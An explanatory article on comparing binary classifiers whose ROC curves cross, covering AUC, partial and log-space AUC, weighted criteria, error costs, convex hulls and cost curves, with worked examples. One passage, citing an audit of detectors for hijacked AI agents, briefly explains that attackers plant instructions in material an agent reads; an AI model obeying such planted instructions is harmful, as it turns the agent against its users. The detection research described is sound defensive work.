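# Choosing between classifiers when ROC curves cross: how the metric decides which model looks best

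## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A binary classifier sorts cases into two groups, such as diseased and healthy patients, or machine-written and human-written texts. Most classifiers give each case a score and flag those that score above a cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the trade-off between catches and false alarms as the cut-off moves. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, hence the name, and it later spread to psychology, medicine and machine learning. To compare classifiers, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number, which they can do in more than one way.

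The choice of metric can decide which classifier looks best. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, includes a task where detectors must tell human writing from text that a language model produced and then reworded. FastDetectGPT had a larger area under the ROC curve than Binoculars, 0.971 to 0.952, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But at the threshold where each detector wrongly flags 1% of the human texts, Binoculars caught 83.0% of the machine texts and FastDetectGPT caught 78.3%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure, so sampling error probably doesn't explain either result.

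### Four outcomes

A positive is a case that has the property of interest, and a negative is a case that lacks it. The score is the number a classifier gives each case. It need not be a probability, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, point out; it only has to run higher for cases that look more like positives. The threshold is the cut-off, and the classifier flags every case whose score reaches it. Each case then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion table (or confusion matrix):

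| | Case is positive | Case is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | True positive (a catch) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| Classifier passes it | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

Four ratios come out of these counts:

- True positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ all positives. Doctors say sensitivity, and computer scientists often say recall.
- False positive rate (FPR) = false positives ÷ all negatives. It equals one minus specificity.
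- Precision = true positives ÷ all flags. Its medical name is positive predictive value.
- Prevalence = positives ÷ all cases, also known as the base rate.

TPR uses only the positive column of the table and FPR only the negative column, so doubling the number of negatives changes neither rate if the new ones are similar to the old. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with prevalence.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, also mixes positives and negatives, and it is misleading when positives are rare. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe a domain with 999 negatives for every positive. A useless rule that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate there.

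When positives are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false even if its FPR is low. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% catches 80 frauds but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. Its precision is therefore 80/1,079, or about 7.4%, which means an investigator would review 12 or 13 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

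Writing π for prevalence, the general formula is

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Dividing through by FPR shows that precision depends only on prevalence and the ratio TPR ÷ FPR, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this to work out how selective a flag must be. At 1% prevalence there are 99 negatives for every positive, so TPR must be 99 times FPR for half of the flags to be right. Since TPR cannot exceed 1, even a detector that catches every positive needs an FPR of about 1% or lower to reach that precision. The paper studies the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will be arrested for a violent offence. At a base rate of 3%, the ratio needed for half of the flags to be right is 32, and published evidence puts current tools between about 2 and 6. At a ratio of 6, the formula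 gives a precision of 16%.

### Drawing the curve by hand

Suppose detector A scores ten cases, five positive and five negative. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, with the two rates that result from setting the threshold at each score.

| Score | Actual class | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | positive | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | positive | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | negative | 0.4 | 0.2 |
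| 0.70 | positive | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | negative | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | negative | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | positive | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | negative | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | negative | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The graph plots FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. With the threshold above 0.95, the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the point is at the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past a positive case moves the point up by one fifth, because there are five positives. Lowering it past a negative case moves the point right by one fifth. The path ends at the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. Joining the points gives the ROC curve. Here it is a staircase, but with thousands of cases the steps would be small enough for the line to look smooth. The curve of a detector that guessed at random would stay near the diagonal,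 while a perfect detector's would go straight up to the top left corner and then across to the top right.

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten would not change it. Pollanen proves that the same is true of any transformation that preserves the order, and concludes that recalibration, which adjusts scores so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, can make the probabilities more accurate but cannot give the detector a better trade-off between catches and false alarms.

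The same curve is sometimes plotted on different axes. Howard and colleagues mention that particle physicists often put TPR on the horizontal axis and the true negative rate, one minus FPR, on the vertical axis. Other authors plot 1/FPR against TPR, which spreads out small differences between very good classifiers.

### One area, two calculations

The AUC, which many papers call the AUROC, is the area under the whole ROC curve. For detector A, it is the total area of five vertical strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The heights add up to 4.0, so the AUC is 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.80.

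We can get the same figure without drawing anything by finding the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The positives at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore all five negatives, for 10 pairs. Those at 0.70 and 0.60 outscore four each, for 8 more, and the positive at 0.30 outscores two. That makes 20 of the 25 pairs, or 0.80.

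Each strip under the curve belongs to one negative case, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. Adding up the strips averages these shares over all the negatives, so the area equals the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order. An AUC of 0.80 therefore means that a random positive outscores a random negative 80% of the time. It does not mean that 80% of the detector's decisions are right, because comparing two scores involves no threshold and no decision.

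Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced radiologists to this interpretation of the area and stressed that it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed within each class. They also showed that each tied pair should count as half a pair. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. With so few grades, many pairs tie. For instance, the reader gave the top grade to 2 normal and 33 abnormal images, and those 66 tied pairs contribute 33 to the total. The total was 2,642 out of 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs, or 0.893, which exactly matches the area given by the trapezoidal rule, where straight lines join the points of the curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. The trapezoidal rule gives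 a slight underestimate because, with only a few grades, the straight lines run below a curve that bulges upward.

### Operating points, dominance and crossing

Anyone who uses a classifier to make decisions has to pick a threshold, which determines a single (FPR, TPR) pair on the ROC curve, called the operating point. Often the user knows only a range of acceptable pairs, such as any with an FPR up to 1%, and that range is the operating region. For example, the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a star classifier with an AUC of 0.986 and suggests using the curve to choose a threshold that keeps enough of the wanted stars at an acceptable false positive rate.

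A second detector, B, scores the same ten cases. From highest score to lowest, B ranks three positives, two negatives, one positive, two negatives, one positive and one negative. The highest TPR each detector reaches at each FPR is as follows.

| FPR | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of detector A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TPR of detector B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

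One ROC curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every FPR and higher at some. Two curves cross if each is higher than the other at some FPR, as the curves of A and B are. B is better for a user who can tolerate no false alarms, since it catches three positives to A's two. A is better at an FPR of 0.2 and has the larger area under the curve, 0.80 to 0.76. Ten cases are too few to support conclusions about real detectors, but crossings in large samples have the same form.

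A dominating classifier catches at least as many positives as its rival at every false positive rate, so no sensible measure built on the curve will rank it lower. Provost and Fawcett make the strong converse claim that one classifier can be declared better only if it clearly dominates over the whole range. They compare three classifiers under three different ceilings on the false positive rate, and a different classifier is best under each. If the ceiling changes after the system is built, a team that has kept only one "best" classifier can't switch to another.

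### The appeal of a single number

Given all this, one might ask why anyone compresses the curve. Part of the answer is convenience, since comparing a dozen curves by eye soon becomes hopeless. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, offered a fuller case, and his reasons still hold up. A classifier's users would ideally minimise the cost of its errors, but they rarely know what a miss or a false alarm costs. Quoting one operating point is no substitute, because a single (FPR, TPR) pair gives no hint of what happens when the threshold moves. Perhaps a slightly higher FPR would buy many more catches, perhaps hardly any. The AUC requires no threshold, no figures for costs and no knowledge of prevalence, so a researcher can compute it on a test set long before anyone has decided how to use the classifier. (Whether it is really free of assumptions about costs is another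 matter, and a contested one.)

Bradley tested six learning algorithms on six medical data sets, and one result shows the appeal of AUC. The task was to predict which heart-surgery patients would bleed excessively, defined so that 25% of patients did. A decision-tree program called C4.5 almost never predicted excessive bleeding. Its accuracy still looked acceptable, because always predicting "normal" would be right for 75% of patients. Its very low AUC showed that the tree did little to distinguish the two groups.

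Because the ROC curve does not depend on prevalence, it does not show how many flags will be false when positives are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail and web browsers. An attacker can hijack such an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, whereas real hijacks are probably a small share of sessions. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that are hard to tell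 from attacks moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The precision formula can therefore convert a result from one prevalence to another only if the mix of negatives stays the same.

Howard and colleagues add that two classifiers can have equal AUCs and still differ at the threshold of interest, for example where FPR must be very low. Some measures cover only that part of the curve, such as the partial AUC, which is the area over a limited range of FPR. Bradley thought the AUC one of the best choices when an evaluation needs a single number or when nobody has yet settled the operating point. For a particular application, he preferred the Neyman-Pearson method, an older procedure from signal detection theory. In this method, the evaluator fixes the sensitivity the application requires and then chooses the classifier and threshold with the highest specificity, or fixes the specificity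 and maximises the sensitivity.

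## Theory: why the ranking can reverse when ROC curves cross

The curves of detectors A and B cross, but with ten cases each curve is a staircase of a few steps. Two invented models with smooth curves make the effect of the metric easier to calculate. With f standing for the FPR, their ROC curves are

Model 1: TPR = f^0.25

Model 2: TPR = 0.5 + 0.5 × f

Model 1's curve rises steeply from the bottom left corner and then flattens. Model 2's curve is a straight line from halfway up the left edge to the top right corner, so Model 2 can catch half of the positives with no false positives.

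The AUC is the integral of TPR from f = 0 to f = 1. It is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 for Model 1 and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for Model 2, so choosing by AUC means picking Model 1. But at an FPR of 1%, Model 1 catches 0.01^0.25 = 31.6% of the positives, while Model 2 catches 50.5%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the gap is wider, with Model 1 catching 17.8% and Model 2 catching 50.05%.

The curves cross where f^0.25 = 0.5 + 0.5 × f. Substituting t = f^0.25 gives t⁴ − 2t + 1 = 0. One solution is t = 1, the top right corner, where all ROC curves meet. Dividing out the factor t − 1 leaves t³ + t² + t = 1, whose only positive solution is t ≈ 0.5437. The curves cross at f = t⁴ ≈ 0.0874, an FPR of about 8.7%, where both models catch 54.4% of the positives. Model 2 is higher at every FPR below that point, and Model 1 is higher at every FPR between that point and 100%.

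Model 2's lead starts at 50 percentage points at the left edge, but it covers a narrow strip, and the area between the curves there is only 0.0076. Model 1's lead peaks at 9.5 points, at an FPR of about 40%, but it covers more than nine tenths of the axis, and the area there is 0.0576. Model 1's AUC is therefore higher by the difference between the two areas, 0.05.

### Scores that produce these curves

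Because only the order of the scores matters, many sets of scores give the same curve. The following are the simplest for these two.

For Model 2, suppose the negatives' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the positives score 2, above every negative, and the other half have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the negatives. A threshold between 0 and 1 that flags a share f of the negatives then catches all of the first half of the positives and a share f of the second half, so the true positive rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × f. A virus scanner that compares files with a list of known fingerprints works roughly this way. A match is close to proof, but the lack of a match does little to show which of the remaining files are dangerous. The positives that score 2 outscore all the negatives and the others outscore half of them on average, so counting pairs again gives an AUC of 0.5 ×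 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

For Model 1, suppose the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, with an average of 1 for the negatives and 4 for the positives. A blood marker that tends to run higher in sick patients would behave roughly like this. The share of negatives above a threshold s is e^(−s), and the share of positives above it is e^(−s/4), the fourth root of the first share. Every score carries a little information, but none identifies the class with certainty. A score near 0 is four times as common among negatives as among positives, and one near 4 is about five times as common among positives. To hold the FPR at 1%, the threshold has to be about 4.6, which is above the positives' own average, so fewer than a third of them pass it.

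The curves cross because the kind of evidence that is useful depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. When false alarms must be rare, only strong evidence helps, and Model 2 provides it for half of the positives. When more false alarms are acceptable, weak evidence about everyone becomes useful too, and Model 2 provides none for the other half of the positives.

### Criteria for part of the curve

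In 1989 McClish, in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, took up the case of a researcher who does not care about the entire range of false positive rates, and suggested numerical integration over the portion of interest. If R(f) stands for the TPR at an FPR of f, the area over a portion is

partial AUC from a to b = ∫ from a to b of R(f) df.

The lower limit a is usually 0. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes the partial AUC as the average TPR over the chosen range multiplied by the width of the range.

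Like the whole AUC, the partial AUC can be expressed in terms of pairs. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines it as the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative and that the negative falls in the chosen slice. If the slice covers false positive rates up to 10%, dividing by its width gives the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative from the highest-scoring tenth of the negatives, the ones most likely to cause false alarms. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), which scores machine recordings by how abnormal they sound, computes this chance directly. The method sorts the normal recordings by score, keeps the top 10% and counts how often an abnormal recording outscores one of them.

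The same count works for detectors A and B. With an FPR limit of 0.2, only the highest-scoring negative of each detector matters. Two of A's five positives outscore it, and three of B's do, so the result is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. B scores higher even though A catches 80% of the positives at an FPR of exactly 0.2 and B only 60%. The area depends on the height of the curve over the whole range from 0 to 0.2, and A's curve reaches 80% only at the end of that range.

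#### Three scales for one area

A raw partial AUC is hard to interpret because its maximum equals the width of the FPR range. With an FPR limit of 10%, Model 2 has a partial AUC of 0.0525, while a perfect classifier has 0.1. Researchers mainly address this in two ways.

One way to normalize a partial AUC is to divide it by the width of its FPR range, which gives the average TPR over that range. *Bayesian Graphical Models under Positivity Constraints* (2026) does this with an FPR limit of 0.15. A perfect classifier then scores 1, but random guessing scores half the limit, here 0.075, rather than the 0.5 that readers expect from an AUC.

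The other is McClish's standardisation. Its formula, as given in MedCalc's *Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, a chapter of a handbook from a maker of statistical software, is

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − min) ÷ (max − min)],

where min is the area a guesser would have over the same range and max is the area of a perfect classifier. For a range from 0 to c, min is c²/2 and max is c. In MedCalc's example the limit is 0.20 and the partial AUC is 0.148, so min is 0.02, max is 0.20, and the standardised value is 0.856. Guessing always scores 0.5 and perfection always scores 1, whatever the limit. If A is the average TPR up to c, the formula simplifies to (1 + A − c) ÷ (2 − c). This rises in a straight line with A, so for a fixed limit the standardised value and the average TPR always rank two classifiers the same way.

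Raw and standardised partial AUCs can look very different. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for ROC analysis, evaluated a neurological scale for predicting which patients would do badly after a brain haemorrhage. Between 90% and 100% specificity, the scale's partial AUC was 3.1% out of a possible 10%. Its average sensitivity in that region was therefore 31%, but the standardised value was 63.7%. Readers who see only a "partial AUC" of 0.64 may think the scale catches most of the patients at risk. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, makes this mistake easy because it returns the standardised value when the user sets a maximum FPR.

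Model 2 scores 0.75 at every limit on McClish's scale. Its curve runs exactly halfway between the diagonal for random guessing and the curve of a perfect classifier, so its area is always halfway between the minimum and maximum. Model 1's standardised value rises with the limit, from 0.625 at 1% to 0.80 at 100%. Standardisation fixes the two ends of the scale, but results at different limits are still not interchangeable.

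#### One point, or a logarithmic axis

The simplest criterion is the TPR at a fixed FPR c, which is R(c). Robin and colleagues describe a test at one specificity as equivalent to a partial AUC test over a very small range. This is consistent with the algebra, because the average height of a continuous curve over a band around c approaches R(c) as the band narrows.

Log-space AUC is a compromise between a point and an area. It is the area under the ROC curve when the FPR axis is logarithmic, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Dividing by the length of the axis gives

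log-space AUC from a to b = [1 ÷ ln(b/a)] × ∫ from a to b of R(f)/f df.

The usual FPR range is 0.001 to 0.1. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* for classifiers that screen chatbot requests for dangerous content, because they considered the ordinary AUC an unreliable guide to performance at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) use the same range for the same reasons in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025), which is about searching for promising drug molecules by computer, also uses it and credits a 2010 paper by Mysinger and Shoichet.

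In this range, random guessing has a log-space AUC of (0.1 − 0.001) ÷ ln 100 = 0.0215. A log-space AUC of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance, though an ordinary AUC of 0.2 would be far below it.

For Model 1, the integral of f^0.25 ÷ f is 4 × f^0.25, so the log-space AUC is 4 × (0.5623 − 0.1778) ÷ 4.605 = 0.334. For Model 2, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0215 = 0.511. Many readers would take the log-space AUC for a variant of the ordinary AUC, but Model 2 scores almost 18 points higher than Model 1 on the log-space AUC and five points lower on the ordinary AUC.

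### All of these are weighted averages

Each criterion averages the TPR along the FPR axis, and they differ only in how much weight they give to each part of the axis. In symbols, every one of them is

∫ from 0 to 1 of R(f) × w(f) df,

where the weight w(f) is never negative and adds up to 1. (The standardised partial AUC is a rescaling of such an average.) The last column of the table shows how much of the weight falls below 8.7%, where Model 2 is higher.

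| Criterion | Weight on the TPR at FPR f | Share of weight below 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 everywhere | 9% |
| Partial AUC up to 10%, divided by 0.1 | 10 from 0 to 0.1, zero beyond | 87% |
| Log-space AUC, 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 ÷ (4.605 × f) inside the range, zero outside | 97% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | all of it at f = 0.01 | 100% |

Statisticians have studied this family since at least 1989. *A Family of Nonparametric Statistics for Comparing Diagnostic Markers* (Wieand, Gail and colleagues, 1989) covers a broad class of statistics that includes both the full AUC and the sensitivity at a fixed specificity. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) defines a weighted AUC as the integral of the ROC curve against any probability distribution on the FPR axis. The AUC, the partial AUC and the sensitivity at one FPR are special cases.

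The distribution can also decline smoothly, as a beta distribution can. With the weight 5 × (1 − f)⁴, which covers the whole axis but favours low FPRs, Model 1 wins by 0.588 to 0.583. With the slightly steeper weight 6 × (1 − f)⁵, Model 2 wins by 0.571 to 0.565. So the reversal does not depend on a sharp cut-off, and a plot of the two weights would not reveal it.

### When the weights do not matter

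Take any two classifiers and let D(f) be the height of the first ROC curve minus the height of the second. On any of these criteria, the difference between their scores is

∫ from 0 to 1 of D(f) × w(f) df.

If the first curve dominates the second, D(f) is never negative. Since w(f) is never negative either, the integral of their product cannot be negative, so no criterion of this kind can rank the dominated classifier higher. The two classifiers can tie only if the criterion puts all its weight at FPRs where their curves touch. For example, a criterion that uses only the TPR at an FPR of 100% always produces a tie, because every classifier has a TPR of 100% there.

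If two ROC curves cross, the first classifier has the higher TPR at some FPR p, and the second has the higher TPR at some other FPR q. Ranking the classifiers by TPR at p therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by TPR at q.

The ranking can also reverse under metrics that use more than a single point. If the curves are continuous, the first must stay ahead throughout some small interval around p, and the second throughout some small interval around q, so partial AUCs over these two intervals disagree in the same way. The weights can even be positive along the whole axis, provided nearly all the weight is in one of the intervals and a tiny remainder is spread over everything else. Since D(f) always lies between −1 and 1, a small enough remainder cannot change the winner.

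For continuous curves, therefore, all non-negative weightings agree on the better classifier exactly when one curve dominates the other. This is why Provost and Fawcett insist on dominance before declaring one classifier better. Two particular metrics may still agree when curves cross, as the AUC and the partial AUC up to 30% do for Models 1 and 2.

MedCalc gives an invented example in which two cancer markers have the same AUC, 0.84, but different partial AUCs. Only patients who test positive go on to an invasive biopsy, so the protocol requires an FPR below 10%. Over that range, the standardised partial AUCs are 0.81 and 0.71.

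### Where the partial AUC changes the winner

The partial AUC is higher for Model 1 only once the FPR limit reaches about 24%, even though Model 1's curve is higher from an FPR of 8.7% onwards.

The average TPR up to a limit c is 0.8 × c^0.25 for Model 1 and 0.5 + 0.25 × c for Model 2. Setting the two equal, with s = c^0.25, gives s⁴ − 3.2s + 2 = 0. The relevant solution is s ≈ 0.7001, or c ≈ 0.240. The table compares the two criteria.

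| FPR limit c | TPR at c, Model 1 | TPR at c, Model 2 | Average TPR up to c, Model 1 | Average TPR up to c, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.316 | 0.505 | 0.253 | 0.503 |
| 5% | 0.473 | 0.525 | 0.378 | 0.513 |
| 8.7% | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.435 | 0.522 |
| 10% | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| 20% | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.550 |
| 24% | 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 30% | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.592 | 0.575 |
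| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

At a limit of 20%, Model 1 catches 67% of the positives and Model 2 catches 60%, yet Model 2 has the higher partial AUC up to 20%. This happens because the partial AUC includes all the area under the curve up to the limit, not just the height of the curve there. Model 2 has built up a lead of 0.0076 by the time the curves cross. Model 1 reduces that lead slowly at first because the curves are still close together, and the two partial areas become equal only at a limit of 24%.

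The same holds for any two curves that cross once. At the crossing, the classifier that is better at low FPRs has the larger partial AUC, so the ranking by partial AUC can only switch at an FPR limit above the crossing. If that classifier also has the larger total AUC, the ranking never switches. Between the crossing and the switch, the classifier that is better at low FPRs has the larger partial AUC up to a given limit, but the other has the higher TPR at that limit.

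A user who will always run the classifier at an FPR of 20% should therefore choose Model 1, whatever the partial AUC says. If the user might end up anywhere between 0 and 20% and considers each value equally likely, the average TPR is the relevant number and Model 2 is better. (A user allowed to switch between the two models at random from case to case can do better than either near the crossing.)

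A related effect occurs in real data. Carrington and colleagues describe McClish's analysis of head scans that one person read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. This is a difference in statistical significance, not a reversal of the ranking, but it arises in a similar way, because a gap at the end of a range can shrink when averaged with the rest.

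Carrington and colleagues have their own objection to the partial AUC, which is that it treats positives and negatives differently. It averages the TPR over a slice of FPRs, but does not average the true negative rate over the corresponding slice of TPRs. Their alternative, the concordant partial AUC, is half the sum of the usual area and the matching horizontal area to the right of the curve. For a slice that starts at zero and ends at c, this simplifies to

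concordant partial AUC = partial AUC up to c + ½ × (1 − c) × R(c).

This measure is therefore also a non-negative weighting of the TPR, but it puts extra weight on the single point at the FPR limit c. For c = 0.1 that point carries 82% of the weight, so the measure behaves much more like the TPR at a fixed FPR than its name suggests. Model 2 still wins at c = 0.1, by 0.300 to 0.298, but Model 1 overtakes it once the limit reaches about 10.5%, a much lower limit than with the ordinary partial AUC.

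### The range as a choice

The lower limit also matters, especially on a logarithmic axis. There it cannot be zero, because the weight 1/f grows without bound as f approaches zero, so the analyst has to choose a positive value. Lowering the limit for log-space AUC from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces Model 1's score from 0.334 to 0.268, but Model 2's only from 0.511 to 0.507.

With the lower limit at 0.001, no upper limit puts Model 1 ahead. Even if the range extends to an FPR of 100%, Model 2 leads by 0.572 to 0.476. The choice of axis can therefore settle the ranking even when the plot covers the entire useful width of the curve.

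For a user who must avoid missing positives, the other end of the curve matters. Such a user might require a TPR of at least 90%, which Model 1 reaches at an FPR of 65.6% and Model 2 only at 80%. Averaged over TPRs from 90% to 100%, the true negative rate is 0.18 for Model 1 and 0.10 for Model 2. Model 1, which also has the higher AUC, is the better choice for this user, though neither model is much use for the purpose.

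Robin and colleagues found a case like this among 141 haemorrhage patients. Between 90% and 100% specificity, a neurological scale had a partial AUC of 3.1% and the blood protein S100β had 3.0%, not a significant difference (p = 0.8). Between 90% and 100% sensitivity, the scale had 4.3% and the protein 1.4%, a significant difference (p = 0.005). Robin and colleagues treated the two as equivalent because they needed high specificity to select patients for special care. A screening programme that had to find nearly every patient at risk would have favoured the scale.

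When ROC curves cross, a researcher can make either model look better by choosing the limit on the false positive rate, even if the arithmetic is correct. With a limit of 20%, Model 1 has an average TPR of 0.535 and Model 2 has 0.550, so Model 2 ranks first. With a limit of 30%, the averages are 0.592 and 0.575, so Model 1 ranks first. Both limits sound reasonable, and a reader who sees only one result cannot tell that the other limit reverses the ranking. MedCalc advises fixing the interval on clinical grounds before the analysis, and calls choosing it afterwards a form of data dredging.

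## Theory: the error costs that each criterion assumes

A limit on the false positive rate is usually a proxy for a judgement about error costs. Someone who sets it at 1% rather than 10% thinks false alarms are costly compared with misses, or knows that negatives far outnumber positives. Even rough estimates of the two costs are enough to choose the best point on each ROC curve, and often to choose between two crossing curves.

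### The price of a false alarm

Suppose that every miss costs the same, every false alarm costs the same, and correct decisions cost nothing. With π for prevalence, the average cost per case is

π × cost of a miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm × FPR.

Dividing by π × cost of a miss, which is the same for every classifier, leaves 1 − TPR + m × FPR, where

m = [(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [π × cost of a miss].

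The operating point with the lowest error cost is therefore the one with the largest TPR − m × FPR, which we call its net value. Raising FPR by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises TPR by more than m percentage points.

In the ROC plane, points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line of slope m. The lowest-cost point on a curve is the last one that a line of slope m touches as it moves up and to the left. When positives are rare or misses have a low cost, the line is steep and this point is near the bottom left corner. When misses have a high cost, the line is shallow and the point is near the top right.

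At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 negatives for every positive. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, m is 9.9. Model 1's best point is where the slope of its curve, 0.25 × f^(−0.75), equals 9.9. At that point, its FPR is 0.74%, it catches 29.3% of the positives, and its net value is 0.22. Model 2's curve has a slope of 0.5, which is below 9.9, so its best point is at an FPR of zero, where it catches half of the positives and has a net value of 0.50.

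If a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms, m is 0.495. Model 1 does best at an FPR of 40%, where it catches 80% of the positives, for a net value of 0.60. Model 2's slope of 0.5 is slightly more than m, so its net value is highest at the top right corner, where everybody is flagged. The net value there is 0.505, which can be achieved without a model.

Model 1's best net value is 0.75 × (0.25 ÷ m)^(1/3), which equals Model 2's 0.5 when m = 27/32, or about 0.84. The table shows the corresponding error costs at 1% prevalence.

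| A miss costs as much as | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| fewer than 117 false alarms | Model 2, at an FPR of zero |
| 117 to 396 false alarms | Model 1, at an FPR of 19.8% or more |
| more than 396 false alarms | flag everybody |

At 10% prevalence, the switch from Model 2 to Model 1 happens at a much lower cost ratio, when a miss costs about 11 times as much as a false alarm. At any prevalence, a user who minimises cost switches directly from Model 2 at an FPR of zero to Model 1 at an FPR of 19.8%, and so never operates at 8.7%, where the curves cross.

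### Mixing two models

A user with a ceiling on false alarms may still want to operate in that gap, and can do better there than either model alone by sending each case at random to one of the two. Model 2 catches 50% of the positives at an FPR of zero, and Model 1 catches 66.7% at an FPR of 19.8%. Changing the odds of using each model moves the result along the straight line between these two points. Sending 50.6% of the cases to Model 1 gives an FPR of 10% and catches 58.4% of the positives, compared with 56.2% for Model 1 alone and 55.0% for Model 2 alone at the same FPR.

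That line, followed by the rest of Model 1's curve, is the ROC convex hull of the two models. It has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of both curves. Provost and Fawcett built their method for comparing classifiers on it, because an operating point below the hull never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and the prevalence. A third model that caught 57% of the positives at an FPR of 10% would beat both Model 1 and Model 2 there, but that point would still be below the line, so it would never minimise cost. Two ROC curves can therefore cross without the costs affecting which model to choose, if one curve rises above the other only where it is still under the other's hull.

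Mixing does not reduce the cost. Along a straight line the net value is highest at one of the ends, unless m equals the slope of the line, in which case every mixture has the same cost. Mixing helps users who have to respect a ceiling, but it means that two identical cases can get different decisions by chance.

A single model's ROC curve also has a convex hull. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives a hypothetical curve with a dent in it. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, but the area under its hull is 0.75, because choosing at random between thresholds on either side of the dent beats every threshold inside it.

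### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed a plot that puts the costs on the horizontal axis instead. In the notation used here, the position on that axis is

x = 1 ÷ (1 + m),

which runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. If the two errors cost the same, x is simply the prevalence. The vertical axis shows the cost as a share of the worst possible cost, which is that of getting every case wrong.

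Each point on a ROC curve becomes a straight line on this plot, running from a height of FPR on the left to a height of 1 − TPR on the right. A classifier with many thresholds has many such lines, and the lowest one at each x gives its cost curve, assuming that the user always sets the best threshold. Each segment of the cost curve corresponds to one corner of the ROC convex hull. The vertical gap between two classifiers' curves is the difference in their costs.

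On a set of Japanese credit applications, Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a rule that tests only one attribute. The two cost curves crossed at x = 0.445, and the rule had the lower expected cost to the right of that point. The curves for Models 1 and 2 cross at x = 0.54, and Model 2 has the lower expected cost to the left.

The plot also shows when a classifier is worse than no classifier. The two diagonals show the costs of flagging nothing and flagging everything, and a classifier is useful only where its cost curve runs below both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment that tested decision trees on sonar data with cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. The original researcher had duplicated training cases of one class to make the trees more sensitive to it. The trees beat both diagonals only for x between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios 5:1 and 10:1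 were outside that range, so giving every case the same answer would have had a lower cost there than any of the trees.

If every x is equally likely, the area under the cost curve is the expected cost, which is 0.176 for Model 1 and 0.167 for Model 2. Model 1 has the higher AUC, but it also has the higher expected cost under this way of averaging.

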